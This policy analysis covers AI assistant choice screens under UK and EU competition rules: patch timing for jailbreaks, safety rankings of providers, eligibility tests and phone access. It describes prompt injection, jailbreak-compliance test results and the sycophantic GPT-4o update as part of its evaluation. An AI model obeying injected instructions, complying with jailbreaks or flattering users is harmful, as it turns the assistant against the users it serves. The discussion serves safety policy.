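Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on every assistant. Each developer takes ten days on average to fix it, with the time varying at random (an exponential distribution). If everyone uses the same assistant, they are all safe after ten days on average. With ten equally popular assistants, the average user still waits ten days, but the slowest developer takes about 29:

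10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

The fastest of the ten finishes its fix after about one day. If news of that fix shows attackers how the jailbreak works, the other 90 percent of users face a publicly known flaw for another ten days on average. With a single assistant, the flaw is already fixed when the news comes out.

This danger is smaller for AI assistants than for software like PHP. Attackers can study a PHP patch line by line, but an update to ChatGPT stays on OpenAI's servers. The researcher can also keep the jailbreak secret until all ten developers are ready. But then anyone else who discovers it has about 29 days to use it against the slowest developer's users.

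Competition could make up for some of this. Arora and colleagues found that companies patched a shared flaw much sooner when a direct rival had it too. If competition cut each developer's average patch time to five days, the average user would be safer than with a monopolist that took ten, although the slowest developer to patch each flaw would still take about 15.

Finding the flaw may be harder than fixing it. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one session in a million, and one in a thousand people who get that advice reports it. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, so OpenAI would get its first report within about half a day. A developer with 10 million sessions a month would wait about eight years for its first. Either way, around 1,000 people would get the dangerous advice before anyone reported it.

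If ten developers' models all have this flaw and each developer waits for its own first report, the total comes to about 10,000 people instead of 1,000. Developers could avoid most of that by sharing incident reports, which would be far easier than merging into one company.

### How much safety differs between providers

A panel of experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. The index covers areas such as risk assessment, governance and openness, so it measures how companies behave more than how often their assistants harm people. A secretive company with a fairly safe product could score badly.

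In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, compared the models more directly by testing DeepSeek's against American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The US government wants American AI to win, which is a reason for some caution, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

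Both assessments are about a year old, a long time when developers release new models every few months. Still, they suggest that the best and worst providers differ enough to matter to someone choosing an assistant.

The American test measured resistance to jailbreaks and to hijacking. Resistance to jailbreaks mostly protects other people from malicious users, who can already download whichever assistant is easiest to abuse, with or without a choice screen. Hijacking harms the user, so someone who picks an unfamiliar assistant from a choice screen and lets it read their email could lose their passwords if its developer protected it poorly.

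### The random places

Under the UK plan, the seven random places would go to providers outside the five most popular. *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* lists DeepSeek and You.com, alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as examples of chatbots. If DeepSeek were one of 25 qualifying providers and missed the top five, it would appear on 35 percent of screens. If one in 100 people who saw it picked it, 3,500 of every million people shown a screen would choose DeepSeek. This is a small number, but these people might never have tried DeepSeek otherwise.

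Small brands aren't always less safe. DuckDuckGo's duck.ai, for example, uses other developers' models, and those developers do much of the safety training. Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either. Meta AI comes with WhatsApp, but Meta got the same grade as DeepSeek.

OpenAI (2026) wants the CMA to stop filling some places at random and choose every provider by popularity. That would keep obscure assistants off the screen, but it would also benefit the company with the most popular assistant and favour Meta AI over a careful newcomer. A minimum safety standard would address safety more directly.

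### Whether users can judge safety

People would find it very hard to compare the safety of assistants. Suppose one assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 10,000 and another in 1 in 1,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day with each for a week has a 0.7 percent chance of seeing the first one fail and a 7 percent chance of seeing the second one fail. Most people would notice no difference, even though the second is ten times as dangerous. They would also have to recognise bad advice when they got it, and many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not.

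The CMA found that some people confuse search engines with browsers. Its January draft therefore put an information screen before the list. At the CMA's February roundtable, participants asked how this screen would alert users to tangible risks. The CMA replied that it wanted the screen to explain the choice and its consequences, and to describe each service briefly without overwhelming people.

A short description could include a test result, such as how often an assistant obeyed instructions hidden in a web page. But an independent tester would have to run the test and repeat it whenever the model changed. Adding the result might also favor well-known assistants, because Google did better in BEUC's mock-ups when the descriptions were longer. People who are unsure what a safety score means may choose a name they know.

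### Eligibility criteria as a safety gate

If users can't judge safety, the eligibility criteria could require it. The January draft had four criteria, all about whether a service worked and presented itself as a search engine. It would also have required Google to select providers "by reference only to the Eligibility Criteria". Google would therefore have had no clear basis for rejecting a good search service whose model encouraged delusions.

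A technology trade association asked at the roundtable whether the criteria would cover consumer protection and security. The CMA replied that it expected its proposed criteria to allow such factors to be considered. The four criteria gave little basis for this, since the closest one required only "the expected general search experience".

The September version is better on this point because it adds technical and security requirements. But the CMA's announcement didn't mention how an assistant should respond to a suicidal user or a request for help with a weapon. Security requirements usually concern stolen data, intruders and software flaws. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have passed a test of that kind because it involved no security breach.

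Some failures involve both security and model behaviour. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the assistant obeys them as if they came from its user. An assistant that searches the web routinely reads pages written by strangers, so resistance to prompt injection would be a natural test for a search choice screen and would fit easily within the CMA's wording. Tests for flattery or bad medical advice would be harder to fit into a rule whose legal purpose is open choice.

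Google would apply whichever criteria the CMA adopts. According to its Android website, it already approves applicants for its EU choice screens. The *Submission* calls this "a clear conflict of interest", arguing that people are less likely to leave Google when the screen lists fewer alternatives. It recommends that the CMA decide who qualifies, or at least supervise Google closely. OpenAI asks for a formal complaints and appeals process. It also warns that Google, which controls the software rivals have to connect to, could use technical compatibility as a hidden eligibility test.

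The conflict of interest is worse for a safety test than for a checklist, because assessing safety takes judgement. A company that competes with the applicants would gain most by rejecting the strong ones and admitting the weak ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a safety test should do. There is no evidence that Google would do this, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on Google's restraint.

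CCIA argues that too much openness might force Google to reveal how it detects risks to people's data, which would make those risks harder to control. This is a good reason to keep detection methods confidential, but not to withhold them from the CMA. Google could also still publish the standard that applicants have to meet.

If meeting the entry requirements took six months and a large team, only the biggest developers would bother, and the screen would offer little variety. The CMA could reduce this burden by accepting a single test of a model for all the brands that license it. It would also need a way to remove an assistant quickly, because a six-monthly review is far too slow to deal with a bad update released overnight.

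### Access to the phone

An unsafe assistant can do more harm if it can use the phone itself. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 Android features to rival assistants, most of them by 1 August 2027. One of these, screen automation, lets an assistant open apps in a hidden window and imitate the user's taps, for example to order groceries. Another gives the assistant a continuous stream of data from the microphone, camera and screen.

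According to TechSpot, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, said the EU's decisions "risk undermining vital privacy and security safeguards for millions of Europeans". ICLE's *EU’s Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) lists surveillance, stolen passwords and unauthorised purchases among the dangers. These dangers are realistic, and the hijacking test of DeepSeek shows that some models are much easier to turn against their users than others. But Gemini could also fall for a malicious message. Reserving the access for Gemini gives attackers fewer assistants to target, but it also leaves everyone who uses the phone's full features dependent on Google's defences.

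The European Commission replies that safeguards are in place. In June Rita Wezembeek, a director in its digital department, called the security objection a "non-argument" because the Digital Markets Act lets companies take the steps needed to protect their systems and users, according to MLex (2026). She also said that only "reputable search engines" would get Google's search data, under strict contracts, but that safeguard doesn't cover an assistant that can tap buttons in a banking app.

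The July decision does more to address it. Users must be able to consent to each assistant's access. For five sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may require rivals to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, within four weeks of each application. This is better than the UK's arrangement because Google isn't the only judge.

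There are still some gaps. The Commission's list of five features doesn't mention the stream of microphone and camera data, which rivals can access under the same consent rules as Google. Consent protects people poorly if they can't tell which assistants are safe. A certificate may also go out of date as soon as the developer changes the underlying model. Google has to publish draft terms for the certificates by 1 February 2027, and a requirement to retest after major model changes would be an obvious term to include.

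ICLE's competition director, Dirk Auer, objects that the Commission wants "objective and verifiable evidence" of harm before Google can restrict a rival, a condition he says the Act doesn't contain. The two sides agree that Google may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures but disagree about how much proof it needs. Waiting for evidence of harm is risky with a new kind of product, because the first evidence may be a large theft. But without some burden of proof, Google could block any rival by calling it unsafe.

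Auer also predicts that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants, because Google may delay or weaken Gemini there instead of sharing its access. Apple has already withheld its new Siri features from the EU, so the prediction is plausible. Wezembeek says Apple "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday", and withholding a product is also a way to pressure a regulator. Losing the new Siri reduces model diversity less than it seems, because Apple is basing its models on Gemini.

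Auer argues that the decision takes away the trailing company's main advantage, since ChatGPT has about 70 percent of chatbot use in the EU. ChatGPT's share is lower in Similarweb's figures, but it still leads. If Google did withdraw Gemini's best features, many Gemini users would probably move to ChatGPT, increasing concentration.

### A substitute when one assistant fails

Having several providers improves safety mainly by letting people switch when one fails. But a substitute only helps if it runs on a different model and has enough computing power for the new users. ChatGPT has about 81 percent of sessions. If it went down and all its users switched, the other assistants would have to handle more than five times their normal traffic, and some would probably fail too.

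| Leader's share of sessions | Traffic the others must handle if it fails |
|---|---|
| 81% (today) | 5.3 times normal |
| 80% (1-point shift) | 5.0 times normal |
| 66% (15-point shift) | 2.9 times normal |
| 10% (ten equal assistants) | 1.1 times normal |

The shift would therefore have to be large to make the alternatives much more useful in an emergency. In practice, not everyone would switch at once, and people can put off many tasks for a few hours.

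A recall could last much longer than an outage. OpenAI was able to withdraw the sycophantic update within days because it could restore an earlier version. If all of a developer's models shared a serious flaw, the only safe replacement would come from another company. A regulator would also find it easier to order a dangerous assistant offline if hospitals and schools could switch to another one the same day.

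The EU decision would make switching easier, because Google can't restrict the Android features to the default assistant. Someone could keep a second assistant set up with access to their calendar and messages, but this would give attackers a second way in. If each assistant had a 1 percent chance per year of being hijacked, and the risks were independent, having both would raise the chance of at least one hijacking to almost 2 percent.

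Independent models are also useful for checking one another. In the earlier example, two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 60. Comparing their answers flags 140 of the first model's 200 mistakes, but also raises 100 false alarms, where the first model is right and the second is wrong. A researcher who had only copies of the first model would get no warning of these mistakes.

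A developer with 1 percent of the market can expose ChatGPT's mistakes in this way as well as one with 40 percent, if its model is accurate and independently built. A choice screen would help mainly if it brought a small developer enough users to stay in business.
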